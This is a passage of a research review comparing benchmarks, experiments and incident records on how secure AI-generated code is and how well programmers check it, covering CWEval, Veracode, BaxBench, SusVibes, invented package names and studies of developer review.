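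Some newer models make mistakes that older ones avoided. One task calls for a program that searches a text for something the user supplies. Older flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote a plain text search. The newest ones wrote code that treats the user's input as a regular expression, a pattern that can match many different texts. This makes the search more powerful but less safe, because some patterns take a computer an extremely long time to check, and an attacker who supplies both the pattern and the text can tie up the server.

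The share of insecure programs also depends on the programming language. In tasks that verify a digitally signed token, 73% of working Go programs were insecure, compared with 4% of working Python programs. The Go programs accepted tokens signed with any algorithm from a certain group, while Python's library requires the program to name the exact algorithm. When the task was to read YAML, a format often used for settings files, about 80% of working Python programs were insecure, mostly because they used an unsafe loader that the task file imports. JavaScript's loader is safe by default, and none of the working JavaScript programs had this flaw.

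The models often used whatever the surrounding code provided, as with the moderator check in the early Copilot study. A library with safe defaults may so prevent some weaknesses better than a newer model would. But CWEval has only one or two tasks for several weakness types, so these results may not hold for other code with the same weakness.

### GPT, Claude and Llama

In *Smarter, but Not Safer*, Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues had already used CWEval to test four releases each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama. They generated ten programs per task and reported that the gap for ten attempts was 10% for GPT-5.2, 17.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 25.2% for Llama 4 Scout.

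The title of Cannavale and colleagues' paper is too pessimistic. They call the improvement in GPT and Claude practically marginal and put it at about 5 points, which is roughly the change from the first release to the second. By their own estimates, the gap narrowed from the first release to the fourth by 21.6 points for GPT, about two thirds of its original gap, and by 12.9 points for Claude. Only Llama showed no significant change.

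Cannavale and colleagues suggested that open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, were stagnating while proprietary ones improved, but Llama was the only open-weight family they tested. All five in the later study improved, and DeepSeek's gap narrowed much more than the gap for Google's proprietary models.

The two studies agree on which weaknesses persist and on at least one that has returned. In CWEval's tasks that test for reading past the end of a block of memory, early GPT and Claude models almost never made this error, whereas GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made it in all their working programs. Cannavale and colleagues attribute this to newer models attempting low-level optimisations that older ones did not.

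### Veracode's flat results

The best-known evidence that security has not improved comes from Veracode, a company that sells security testing and began its *GenAI Code Security Report* series in July 2025. Each of the 80 tasks in Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025) is a function with a missing part and a comment that describes what belongs there. The tasks cover four weakness types in Java, JavaScript, C# and Python, with five tasks for each combination. Veracode checks the finished code with its own scanner.

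The average share of secure results was 55% in the first report. It was still 55% in Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), and 56% in its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). GPT-5.5 scored highest of the 11 newly tested models, at 68%.

Veracode contrasts these scores with the share of programs that now compile, which is nearly 100%. A program that compiles can be translated into a form the computer can run, but it may still do the wrong thing, and Veracode does not run functional tests. It did check a small sample by hand, and found that code that was secure only because it didn't do its job was extremely rare.

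The company has a commercial interest in finding that generated code needs security testing. That is no reason to dismiss its results, especially since Veracode also published the cases where models did well. Some of the figures are hard to reconcile, though. In the 2026 report, the average scores by weakness type are:

| Weakness | Secure results |
|---|---|
| Insecure cryptographic algorithms | 87% |
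| SQL injection | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% |
| Log injection | 12% |

Each type has 20 of the 80 tasks, so the overall average should be about 49%, not the reported 56%. Veracode also reports 51% for models specialised in coding and 52% for general-purpose ones, both below 56%. The most likely explanation is that the 56% figure and the breakdowns cover different sets of models.

GPT-5.5 does not have the highest score in the series. In October 2025, Veracode reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini and 70% for GPT-5. The difference does not show a decline, because the margin of error for one model on 80 tasks is about 10 percentage points either way.

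### Why one line is flat and the other improves

Part of the disagreement comes from averaging across companies. In Veracode's October 2025 results, GPT-5 scored 11 points higher than GPT-4.1, while recent models from other companies stayed between 49% and 59%. Averaging them all hides much of OpenAI's improvement, whereas the CWEval studies follow each model family separately.

Veracode tested the same four Claude Sonnet releases as Cannavale and colleagues, so averaging can't explain the results for Claude. On CWEval, the gap narrowed by 12.9 points from the first release to the last. Veracode's scores for the same releases were 51%, 51%, 53% and 50%.

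Results also depend on which weaknesses a benchmark tests. Half of Veracode's tasks test for cross-site scripting and log injection, where most models fail. If models became perfect on SQL injection and cryptography but did not improve on the other two, the average of the four types would rise only from 49% to 57%. Veracode also leaves out weaknesses like path traversal because the right fix depends on which files an application is supposed to reach. On CWEval, path traversal is one of the areas where GPT and Claude improved most, with Claude Sonnet's conditional vulnerability rate falling from 0.99 to 0.44.

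If the mix were the whole explanation, the two benchmarks would give similar results for the weaknesses they share. They do for log injection. Models failed 88% of these tasks in Veracode's first report, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025), and the rate was the same in 2026. On CWEval, nearly all working programs fail the log-injection tests.

For OpenAI's models, Veracode's benchmark and CWEval are probably consistent on cross-site scripting. GPT-5's 70% score on Veracode's benchmark means it passed 56 of 80 tasks. Even if it passed all 40 tasks on SQL injection and cryptography, it must have passed at least 16 of the 40 on cross-site scripting and log injection (40%), compared with an average of about 14% across models. In CWEval, OpenAI's models improved greatly on cross-site scripting but hardly at all on log injection, so most of these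 passes were probably on cross-site scripting.

The benchmarks give conflicting results for Claude. On CWEval, all of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's working programs were vulnerable to cross-site scripting, but none of Claude Sonnet 4's or 4.5's were. A similar change on Veracode's tasks would have raised the total score by up to 25 points, but the score stayed flat.

One possible reason is that the benchmarks use different kinds of test. If a model writes its own code to neutralise a visitor's text, a dynamic test can confirm that the code works, but a scanner may report a flaw because it doesn't recognise the code. Another possible reason is that the tasks differ. Veracode avoided variable names that make it obvious which text needs cleaning, so its tasks may be harder. CWEval has few tasks on cross-site scripting, and Claude may have learned to handle those without improving in general.

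Veracode chose weakness types for which it considers its scanner very accurate, to avoid reviewing the results by hand. Running hostile inputs against the Claude programs that the scanner flagged would show whether they are insecure. For now, both kinds of test indicate that OpenAI's models have improved, while only CWEval indicates that Claude has.

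## Security tests of whole applications and repository changes

A test of a single function can only find flaws within that function. Coding agents now build whole applications and add features to large projects, where two pieces of code that each look correct can be insecure together.

### Flaws that appear only in larger systems

One such flaw is a missing access check. The invoice page must show customers only their own invoices, and enforcing that rule depends on the shop's login code in other files. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) describes a real case from Home Assistant, an open-source program for controlling household devices. Home Assistant published its error log at a web address using a feature meant for plain files, which its web server delivers without checking whether the visitor has logged in. Anyone on the network could therefore read the log, which could contain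 sensitive data. The faulty line looks harmless to a reader who doesn't know how the server treats plain files.

Dangerous input can also pass through several files before it does harm. One function might save the name a visitor types into a form, another might load it later, and a third might paste it into a database command. If whoever writes each function assumes that another one removes dangerous characters, those characters can end up in the command.

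A complete application also needs settings and passwords. An agent might leave a web framework in debugging mode, which shows visitors internal details when something fails, or write the database password into a file that later becomes public. The application still works with either mistake, so it passes functional tests.

Agents also tend to repeat flaws already in a project. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 on backends, the parts of web applications that run on the server. The share of backends that both worked and were secure fell when the neighbouring code was insecure and rose when it was secure. The paper also tested these three, along with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on C and C++ projects, and every agent did worse among insecure code than among secure code. In 2021, Copilot's suggestions depended on the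 surrounding code in much the same way.

### BaxBench and attacks on finished backends

*BaxBench* (2025) tests whether a model can write a complete backend that works and withstands attacks. Its 392 tasks combine 28 applications with 14 web frameworks in six programming languages. The model receives a formal description of the requests that the application must handle and returns all the code in one go. The evaluation software then starts the application in a sandbox, sends it ordinary requests to check whether it works, and runs attacks that security experts wrote in advance.

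The original study tested 11 models from 2024 and early 2025. The best, OpenAI's o1, produced a working application for about 60% of the tasks. Across the models, attacks succeeded against about half of the working applications. The share of working applications with flaws may be higher, because the attacks did not cover every weakness.

The share of working applications may understate models' programming ability. *SecPI* (2026) notes that models that are otherwise good at coding score very poorly on BaxBench, and suggests that the benchmark's unusual task format may be the reason. This affects the security finding less, because that finding covers only the applications that worked.

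A newer study, *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), found a very similar result. It tested Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model from March 2026, on the Python, JavaScript and Go tasks. The model produced working applications 65.9% of the time and working, secure ones 33.8% of the time, so 49% of its working applications were insecure. The insecure share was 42% in JavaScript, 50% in Python and 56% in Go.

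*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports a better result from a much smaller run of 28 applications in one Python framework. Of these, 26 worked and 17 of those also withstood the attacks, so 35% of the working applications were insecure. With only 26 applications, that figure has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. The security tests failed to finish for five of the 28, so some of the 17 may not have faced every attack.

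Neither result shows how well the strongest agents of late 2026 would do. Gemma 4 31B is a weaker model, and it wrote each application without being able to run it. An agent that can test its own work should produce more working backends, but it will not necessarily test them against attacks.

### Why RealSec-bench scores are so low

*RealSec-bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest scores. It tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, and reports that each produced code that was both working and secure on less than 6% of the tasks in one attempt, though another passage in the paper puts the ceiling at 8%.

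The benchmark has 105 tasks from 30 Java projects. Each task is to rewrite a function in which CodeQL, a language model and human experts had all found a vulnerability. The model being tested works from a description of the function that does not mention security.

Most of the failures occurred because the code did not pass the functional tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on these tests but passed them on only 16.2% of the tasks, which would have been its combined score if all its working code had been secure. If its combined score was close to 6%, about 63% of its working functions were insecure, which is poor but not far from what other benchmarks show.

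The models also had to write each function in one go, without opening the project's other files or running anything, and with room for only 4,096 tokens of text, conditions that few programmers would choose. Wang and colleagues tried adding related code from the project to the request, but this did little to improve security.

The choice of weaknesses lowers the scores further, because log injection accounts for 56% of the tasks and models nearly always fail to prevent it, even in single functions. The security verdicts are also imperfect. CodeQL scans the code, and a group of language models then dismisses alerts that look false. When Wang and colleagues checked 89 alerts by hand, about 18% of those the method had kept were false alarms.

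RealSec-bench is unusual in recording how many functions the dangerous data passes through. In about a fifth of the tasks, the data takes more than three steps between functions, and the maximum is 34. The results are too sparse to confirm the expectation that these tasks are the hardest. GPT-4.1 scored 5.7% (six successes out of 105) on flaws contained in one function and zero on those spanning one step, while Qwen3-235B scored 1.9% (two out of 105) on those spanning two steps.

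The 6% figure is therefore weak evidence of how current agents perform. All five models date from before mid-2025 and, unlike agents, had no way to follow data through a project's files.

### SusVibes and feature requests in real projects

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested agents under more realistic conditions with SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks from open-source Python projects. To build each task, they found a past change that fixed a vulnerability, went back to the version before the fix, and removed the feature that contained the flaw. A model then wrote a request for the missing feature, describing what it should do without mentioning security.

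An agent has to build each feature inside an existing project, and the projects average 236,000 lines of code. The human version, including the fix, takes about 175 lines. Hidden functional tests check whether the feature works, and the security tests that came with the original fix check whether the flaw is back. Zhao and colleagues confirmed that the old, flawed code passes the functional tests but fails the security tests, and that the repaired code passes both. They also rewrote security tests that only one particular implementation could pass.

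Claude Sonnet 4, Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro were each tested in three harnesses. Claude Sonnet 4 in the SWE-agent harness solved the most tasks, 57.0%, but it solved only 11.8% securely, so 79% of its working solutions contained a security flaw. Gemini 3 Pro solved the most tasks securely, 12.9%.

One of the failures shows how a flaw can depend on code elsewhere in the project. The task was to write Django's password-checking function, and Claude Sonnet 4's version immediately rejected accounts with no usable password. Django's login code deliberately spends as long on a username that doesn't exist as on a real one, so an attacker who gets an unusually fast rejection knows that the account exists. This doesn't give the attacker access to the account, but they can target its owner with fraudulent messages.

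The original programmers wrote every one of these features insecurely the first time and would score 0%, so these results do not show that agents write less secure code than people. They also do not show that four fifths of ordinary features are insecure. A study cited by Santos de Moura and colleagues found exploitable vulnerabilities in at least 11% of a less selective set of 2,500 PHP websites that GPT-4 generated.

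The agents had already received a general reminder to consider security. When Zhao and colleagues also told Claude Sonnet 4 which type of weakness each task involved, its secure rate rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%. Instructions have worked better on complete backends. Naming the likely weaknesses raised Gemma 4 31B's secure rate on BaxBench from 33.8% to 42.2%, although slightly fewer of its applications worked. A general instruction to follow good security practice also substantially improved the backends that Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 wrote from scratch. The newer models may be better at following such advice, or the advice may be easier to follow in a new application than in a large existing project.

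### Newer agents on the same kind of task

Endor Labs, which sells security tools, has run newer agents on an extended version of SusVibes. The scores below come from its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* and from Haynes (2026), *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Agent | Working | Working and secure | Share of working code that is insecure |
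|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 86% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 86% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | 21.8% | 65% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 70% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 59% |

Security improved later than functionality. Claude Opus 4.6 produced far more working code than Claude Sonnet 4, but just as large a share of it was insecure. The newest agents are clearly better at security, though more than half of their working solutions still contain the security flaw.

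Haynes gives an example of why functional tests miss so much. The compiler for Vyper, a language for blockchain programs, used to store a list's new length before copying its contents. This could make a later safety check allow access to memory beyond the end of the list. Reversing the two steps fixes the flaw, but the project's functional tests pass in either order.

The three newest agents in the table produce almost the same share of insecure code. Haynes compares the two latest and suggests that the cause lies more in the problem than in any one model. The similarity could also be a coincidence, because Codex's share has gone up as well as down between models and Endor Labs ran each agent only once per task.

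Endor Labs has a commercial interest in these results, but an academic test produced similar ones. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 in the OpenCode harness produced working code on 93.0% of the SusVibes tasks and code that both worked and was secure on 28.5%. About 69% of its working solutions were insecure, close to the 65% that Endor Labs found for the same model in Codex.

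The large difference in working code between those two tests probably comes mostly from the harness and the scoring rules. In Endor Labs' own results, GPT-5.5 produced working code on 84.9% of the tasks with the Cursor harness but only 62.6% with Codex, while its secure rate barely changed (24.0% and 22.4%). A better harness may produce much more working code without making it much safer.

The original fixes are public, so models may also remember them. Endor Labs uses a language model to look for signs of this and counts remembered fixes as failures. Before this correction, Claude Opus 5 had a secure rate of 46.4% and Fable 5.1 had 41.3%. Afterwards, Fable 5.1 was ahead, which Compagna treats as a new record. The order therefore depends on the correction, which may count too many fixes as failures, because a model that remembered a fix might also have found it unaided. Fable 5.1's lead over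 GPT-6 Astra is about six tasks, which is weak evidence of a difference in security.

The type of task affects how often working code is insecure. In *SecRepoBench*, agents complete a missing part of a partly written feature. GPT-5 in the OpenHands harness produced working code 79.6% of the time and working, secure code 51.3% of the time, so only about 36% of its working code was insecure. The surrounding code probably leaves fewer security decisions to the agent. The problem is not limited to Python or to SusVibes, however. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) has 450 tasks in seven languages, with each of its 150 vulnerabilities appearing at three scales. The six agents tested, including ones with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, usually wrote code that worked, but it was rarely secure.

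Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra are close predecessors of the leading models of December 2026, so these scores are a much better guide to current agents than those from RealSec-bench or the original BaxBench study. A team that asks a current agent for a security-sensitive feature should expect a substantial chance of a security flaw, even when the code passes every functional test. The chance is probably much lower for ordinary features, but SusVibes does not measure the difference.

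### IOActive's ranking of 27 systems

*The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026) reports a much broader test, which deserves less weight. The security company IOActive gave 730 programming requests in 27 languages to 27 AI systems, and automatic detectors then searched the code for insecure patterns. The average security score was 58.9%. The best system, OpenAI's Codex app with GPT-5.4 and added security instructions, scored 83.8%.

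IOActive did not run the code or check whether it worked, so a program could score well by leaving out the risky part of the task. The ranking suggests that this affected the results. StarCoder2, a small open model from early 2024, came fourth, ahead of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Apart from the coding apps, all the models scored between 54% and 63%, despite years of development between them. The differences between models are much larger in tests that run the code.

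The report's overall figures are also inconsistent. The average score is 58.9% in one place and 58.1% in another, and the share of Python code with vulnerabilities is 43.4% in one list and 33.7% in the next.

The most useful finding is about unsafe settings, which few other benchmarks cover. Code that sets up servers and cloud services scored 40.5%, compared with 60.8% for the rest. Pattern matching suits this kind of code better than most, because a dangerous setting is often visible in a single line. But the result still needs to be confirmed by deploying the generated settings and trying to break in.

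### Packages that do not exist

Most programs rely on packages, ready-made code that programmers install by name from a public registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. A language model can write a plausible package name that nobody has registered. At first, trying to install the package only causes an error. But almost anyone can publish on these registries, so an attacker who learns which names models tend to invent can register one and fill the package with malicious code. The next person or agent to follow the model's suggestion then installs the attacker's code.

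The largest early study of nonexistent packages in generated code is *We Have a Package for You!*, by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, first released in 2024. They generated 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code with 16 models, including GPT-4 Turbo and CodeLlama. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented more than 205,000 different package names.

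An attack is practical only if models repeat the same names, because the attacker has to guess them in advance. Spracklen and colleagues therefore took requests that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases, the same name came up all ten times.

These rates are probably too high for the agents of late 2026. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) found that models with higher HumanEval scores tended to invent fewer packages, and current models far outperform those in the 2024 study. An agent also tries to install the package itself, so if the name does not exist, it sees the error and can look for a real package. But this doesn't help once an attacker has registered the name, because the installation then succeeds.

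## Experiments and surveys on how programmers check generated code

Benchmarks score code exactly as a model wrote it. In practice, a programmer may fix or discard flawed code before anyone uses it, so the risk also depends on how well people check it. Researchers have studied this mainly by giving an AI assistant to some programmers but not others and comparing their work.

### Two early experiments with Codex

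In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues randomly assigned 33 people to code with an assistant based on Codex and 14 to code without it. About 85% of the 47 participants were students, and the rest wrote code professionally. They had up to two hours for five tasks: encrypting text, signing a message digitally, opening files only from a permitted folder, adding a student to a database, and turning a number into text with commas. The researchers graded every answer by hand for correctness and security.

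On the first four tasks, people with the assistant gave fully secure answers less often than people without it. In the database task, 12 of the 33 people with the assistant, compared with 1 of the 14 without it, left their program open to SQL injection, so text entered as a student's name could run as a database command.

The result is less certain than the paper's abstract suggests. After the researchers controlled for participants' backgrounds, the assistant's combined effect across tasks fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). After they corrected for testing five tasks, the effect was not significant for any single task.

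On every task, people with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Those who trusted the assistant most tended to have insecure answers. In the folder task, people with insecure answers rated their trust in the assistant at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for people with secure answers. However, only about four people with the assistant solved that task securely.

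Some participants checked their code, but only to see whether it worked. One received signing code that lacked a line to load a library. The participant worked out from the error message which library was needed and wrote tests. The tests passed, and the participant submitted the code, which was insecure.

In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) found a much smaller effect. Their 58 participants, nearly all students, had two weeks to write 11 functions in C for a shopping-list program. Half of them, chosen at random, had a weaker Codex model that suggested code as they typed. Three of the researchers then spent about 22 hours reading the submissions together, without knowing who had used the assistant, and counted the security bugs per line.

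The study mainly tested whether the assistant could have raised the rate of severe bugs by more than 10%. The data ruled this out for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly failed to rule it out for functions that also passed the tests (p = 0.06), even though the assisted group's average rate there was 22% lower. When severe bugs were counted per function instead of per line, they were slightly more common in the assisted students' code that compiled, at 2.21 compared with 2.09.

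Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement between the two experiments. In most of Perry and colleagues' tasks, security depended on choosing a safe library or method, and Codex often suggested an unsafe one. Participants without the assistant had to look for a method themselves and might find a warning while searching. The shopping list task in the other experiment mostly tested whether students handled memory carefully in C, and they often didn't, with or without an assistant. Perry and colleagues' one C task also showed no clear difference in security.

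Sandoval and colleagues also found that Codex's suggestions, including ones the students had edited, made up about 34% of the assisted students' code and contained 36% of its bugs. On this task, Codex's suggestions therefore had bugs at about the same rate as the code the students wrote themselves.

The tools tested in both experiments are now outdated, because later assistants program much better than Codex and choose safe methods more often.

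### Freelancers with Gemini

A newer study found a small difference in the other direction. For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) hired freelance developers to build the registration, login and link-saving parts of a website. They analysed results from 159 people, split equally between no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini and the paid version. They asked everyone to pay attention to security, then gave each working submission a point for each of five flaws it avoided.

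The average score was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. These differences were not statistically significant. The table shows the share of working submissions with each flaw:

| Flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Improper input validation | 83% | 90% | 78% |
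| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |

Nearly all participants, with or without AI, failed to prevent cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile website makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a request the visitor never intended. Gemini users did better on password storage and SQL injection, two old problems with standard solutions. If that difference is real, the assistant helped where a safe method is common in public code and did little elsewhere.

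Developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code, but those who reported security experience did no better than those without it. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), an observational study of professional engineers coding with AI, found that their years of work before AI tools arrived did not reliably predict how secure their work was.

The groups in the Gemini study may not have been fully comparable. Jost and colleagues dropped 30 people who had not followed the rules on AI use, including 7 from the group without AI and 14 from the free Gemini group. Because everyone worked remotely, they had to rely on the remaining participants' own reports that they had followed the rules.

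### When somebody else takes over the code

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested whether code written with an AI assistant is harder for the next programmer to change. Their experiment had 151 participants, 95% of them professionals. One group first added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI and some without. The researchers then randomly assigned these solutions to new participants, who had to extend them without AI.

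The new participants took about as long and wrote code of about the same quality whichever kind of solution they received. This is good evidence that the assistants of late 2024 did not produce code that was much harder to work with. Borg works at CodeScene, which sells the quality measure used in the study, but the completion-time result does not depend on that measure.

By design, every programmer in the second phase was new to the code, so the experiment could not show whether people who use an assistant understand their own code less well.

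### Understanding one's own generated code

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, ran an experiment with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java function by hand, wrote another with a chat assistant, and only read the description of a third function. The researchers then planted errors in all three functions, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and asked participants to find them. Participants did not know in advance that they would be tested.

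| Code | Planted errors found | Estimated time per error |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Written with the assistant | 80.0% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

Participants knew their generated code less well than their handwritten code but much better than a stranger's. They finished programming about ten minutes faster with the assistant and needed only half a minute longer to search the result for errors. Several expected the gap to grow with larger programs.

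The experiment measured how well people notice changes to code they have worked on. Participants said they had found 59% of the errors in their handwritten code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in generated code. When the model itself makes a mistake, there is no correct version to remember, so the 80% is not an estimate of how many of a model's own mistakes people catch.

The gap was larger in a randomised experiment with a coding agent. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a website for a variant of noughts and crosses. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write most of the code themselves. Agent users built more accurate websites and finished sooner, but they did much worse on questions about what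 their own code contained and how it behaved.

When the students then had to extend their websites without the agent, those who had used it did only slightly better, even though they started from better code. All the students had used AI, so the comparison shows only the difference between two ways of using it.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied learning in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They had 52 developers learn Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, and gave a randomly chosen half a chat assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. More than half of the developers had at least seven years of coding experience.

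Anthropic, where the research took place, reports average quiz scores of 50% for people who used the AI assistant and 67% for those who didn't. The paper gives a smaller difference of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points. The biggest difference was on debugging questions, which are the most relevant to checking code. The group without AI ran into more errors while working and had to solve them alone, which may be how they learned. The assistant did not make people significantly faster. Anthropic sells coding models, so it had no commercial reason to want these results.

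Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four participants who had it do all the coding averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. But participants chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable ones may simply have asked better questions.

The pilot studies also show that participants in remote research may use AI when they aren't supposed to. In one pilot, 35% of the group without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. If some of the freelancers in the Gemini study secretly used AI, that would have hidden part of any difference between the groups.

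### What programmers say and what they do

Surveys suggest that few programmers check generated code for security, even when they have seen problems. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026) surveyed developers about editors that predict and suggest their next change. While 81.1% had noticed security issues in the suggestions, only 12.3% explicitly verified that suggested code was secure, and 32.0% said they skimmed it or rarely scrutinised it. These answers concern small suggestions inside an editor, where checking is easiest. They also depend on developers' memory and honesty, and developers have some reason to overstate how careful they are.

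Oertel and colleagues avoided that problem by using recordings to see what participants did before handing in each function. About as many participants ran the program with the assistant as without it (25 and 26), and about as many ran the supplied tests (27 and 25). So they did not use the ten minutes they had saved for extra checking. Ten participants, including one who described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done", also said in interviews that they had checked the generated code only superficially.

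Those two findings are consistent. Participants ran the same checks in both conditions, but someone who has written a function by hand has already thought through each line, while generated code may not be examined beyond those checks.

Balepur and colleagues recorded how agent users approved changes. Twenty of the 27 used the button that accepts all changes at once, and only 7 ever accepted them file by file. Those seven averaged 78% on the questions about their code, compared with 66% for those who used "accept all". They had also scored somewhat higher on a test of web programming beforehand, so careful review may not fully explain the difference. Some students said they saw no need to read the changes because they could see the website working.

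Developers sometimes remove generated code after accepting it. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study by Sabouri and colleagues in which developers kept only 52% of the AI suggestions they received. Acceptance rates alone therefore overstate how much generated code developers keep, although they may remove code for many reasons besides flaws.

### Overtrust, reading and volume

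Researchers have proposed several reasons why flaws get past programmers, including overtrust, where people examine code less because they believe the tool is reliable. Perry and colleagues' trust ratings fit this explanation but do not establish it, because people who know little about security may both trust the assistant more and write worse code even without it. Jost and colleagues describe a more direct test by Oh and colleagues, a 30-person laboratory study in which professionals given a tool that had been tampered with to suggest insecure code were more likely to submit insecure programs. This shows that bad suggestions get through, but it does not establish overtrust as the cause, because a person can miss a flaw without trusting the tool too much.

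A second explanation is that reading code is harder than writing it. The planted-error experiment supports a version of this, since people needed more than twice as long per error in code they had never seen as in code they had written by hand. *From Preventive to Reactive* describes a related change among professional engineers, who think about security as they write code by hand but leave it until review when they use an assistant. If they then skip or rush the review, they lose the only point at which anyone would have considered security.

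The third explanation is that agents produce more code than people have time to read. None of the experiments above varied the amount of code, so they don't test this. At the 718 firms that Chen and Stratton followed, reviews took longer after coding agents arrived, but the records don't show whether reviewers missed more flaws. A proper test would give reviewers the same flawed changes under light and heavy workloads and count how many they caught. Adding an AI reviewer may not solve the problem. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers given AI-written reviews found more minor issues, but no more serious ones, and saved no time.

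### Experienced teams with current agents

These experiments are a poor guide to how an experienced team works with the agents of late 2026. Only Balepur and colleagues used an agent, and it ran on GPT-4.1, which is now several generations behind. Newer agents make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones could be harder to spot, and people may look less carefully when they rarely find any. Experiments on students using older models can't show whether these effects outweigh the drop in mistakes.

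Most participants also worked alone, on small programs they would never have to maintain. A team has automatic checks, colleagues who review changes, and people who remember why the code was written the way it was. Experienced reviewers can be strict. The maintainers METR recruited would have rejected about half of the patches that passed SWE-bench's tests.

But reviewers in a team have always read code that somebody else wrote, which was the hardest condition in the planted-error experiment. Until recently, they could ask an author who had thought the code through. If the author only approved an agent's changes, there may be no such person to ask. Testing this would require whole teams working on their own projects, with some changes written by hand and others by agents.

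The experiments are also limited by their short length. If programmers slowly come to trust code they haven't read, as Willison fears, an experiment that lasts an afternoon cannot detect the change. Research on skills faces a similar difficulty. Fan (2026) argues in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that existing studies cannot show whether AI is eroding skills across the population, because controlled experiments cover narrow groups and usage records don't show what people can do unaided.

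## Records of generated code in use, and incidents

Sites such as GitHub keep a history of every change to millions of public projects, so researchers can look for flaws in generated code that people have published. These records cover years of ordinary work, which no experiment does. But they often don't show whether a person or a model wrote a given line, and almost never show whether anyone read it before release.

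### Tracing published vulnerabilities to AI tools

The best-known attempt to count real flaws in generated code is *Vibe Security Radar*, which Georgia Tech's SSLab, a security research group, has run since May 2025. It starts from known vulnerabilities and traces them back to check whether generated code introduced them.

Suppose a researcher reports that an online shop's invoice page lets outsiders fetch files from other folders. The Radar's software collects the public advisory about the flaw and finds the commit that fixed it. It then runs git blame, a command that lists which commit last changed each line of a file, to find the commit that introduced the faulty lines. If that commit carries an AI tool's signature, such as a line naming Claude as co-author or a bot's email address, the flaw becomes a candidate.

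Finally, a language model examines the fix and the earlier commit to assess whether the earlier one caused the vulnerability. According to Vibe Security Radar's description of its method, this step removes commits that merely touched the same file.

The Radar had confirmed 74 cases among 43,849 advisories by 20 March 2026, according to The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* lists 14 of them as critical and 25 as high risk. About 18 dated from 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports 6 for January 2026, 15 for February and 35 for the first 20 days of March.

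The latest total on the project's dashboard is 78 vulnerabilities from 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026, so it doesn't cover agents released since then. The dashboard labels all 78 as "CVEs", although at least one has only a GitHub advisory number.

The Radar had scanned 46,831 advisories by that point but had a fix to examine for only 24% of them, about 11,200. The 78 cases are 0.7% of that smaller group. Hanqing Zhao, the project's founder, told The Register that the count is a lower bound and not a ratio. For the remaining advisories, his team could not detect AI involvement, which doesn't mean that people wrote the code.

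### What the signatures miss

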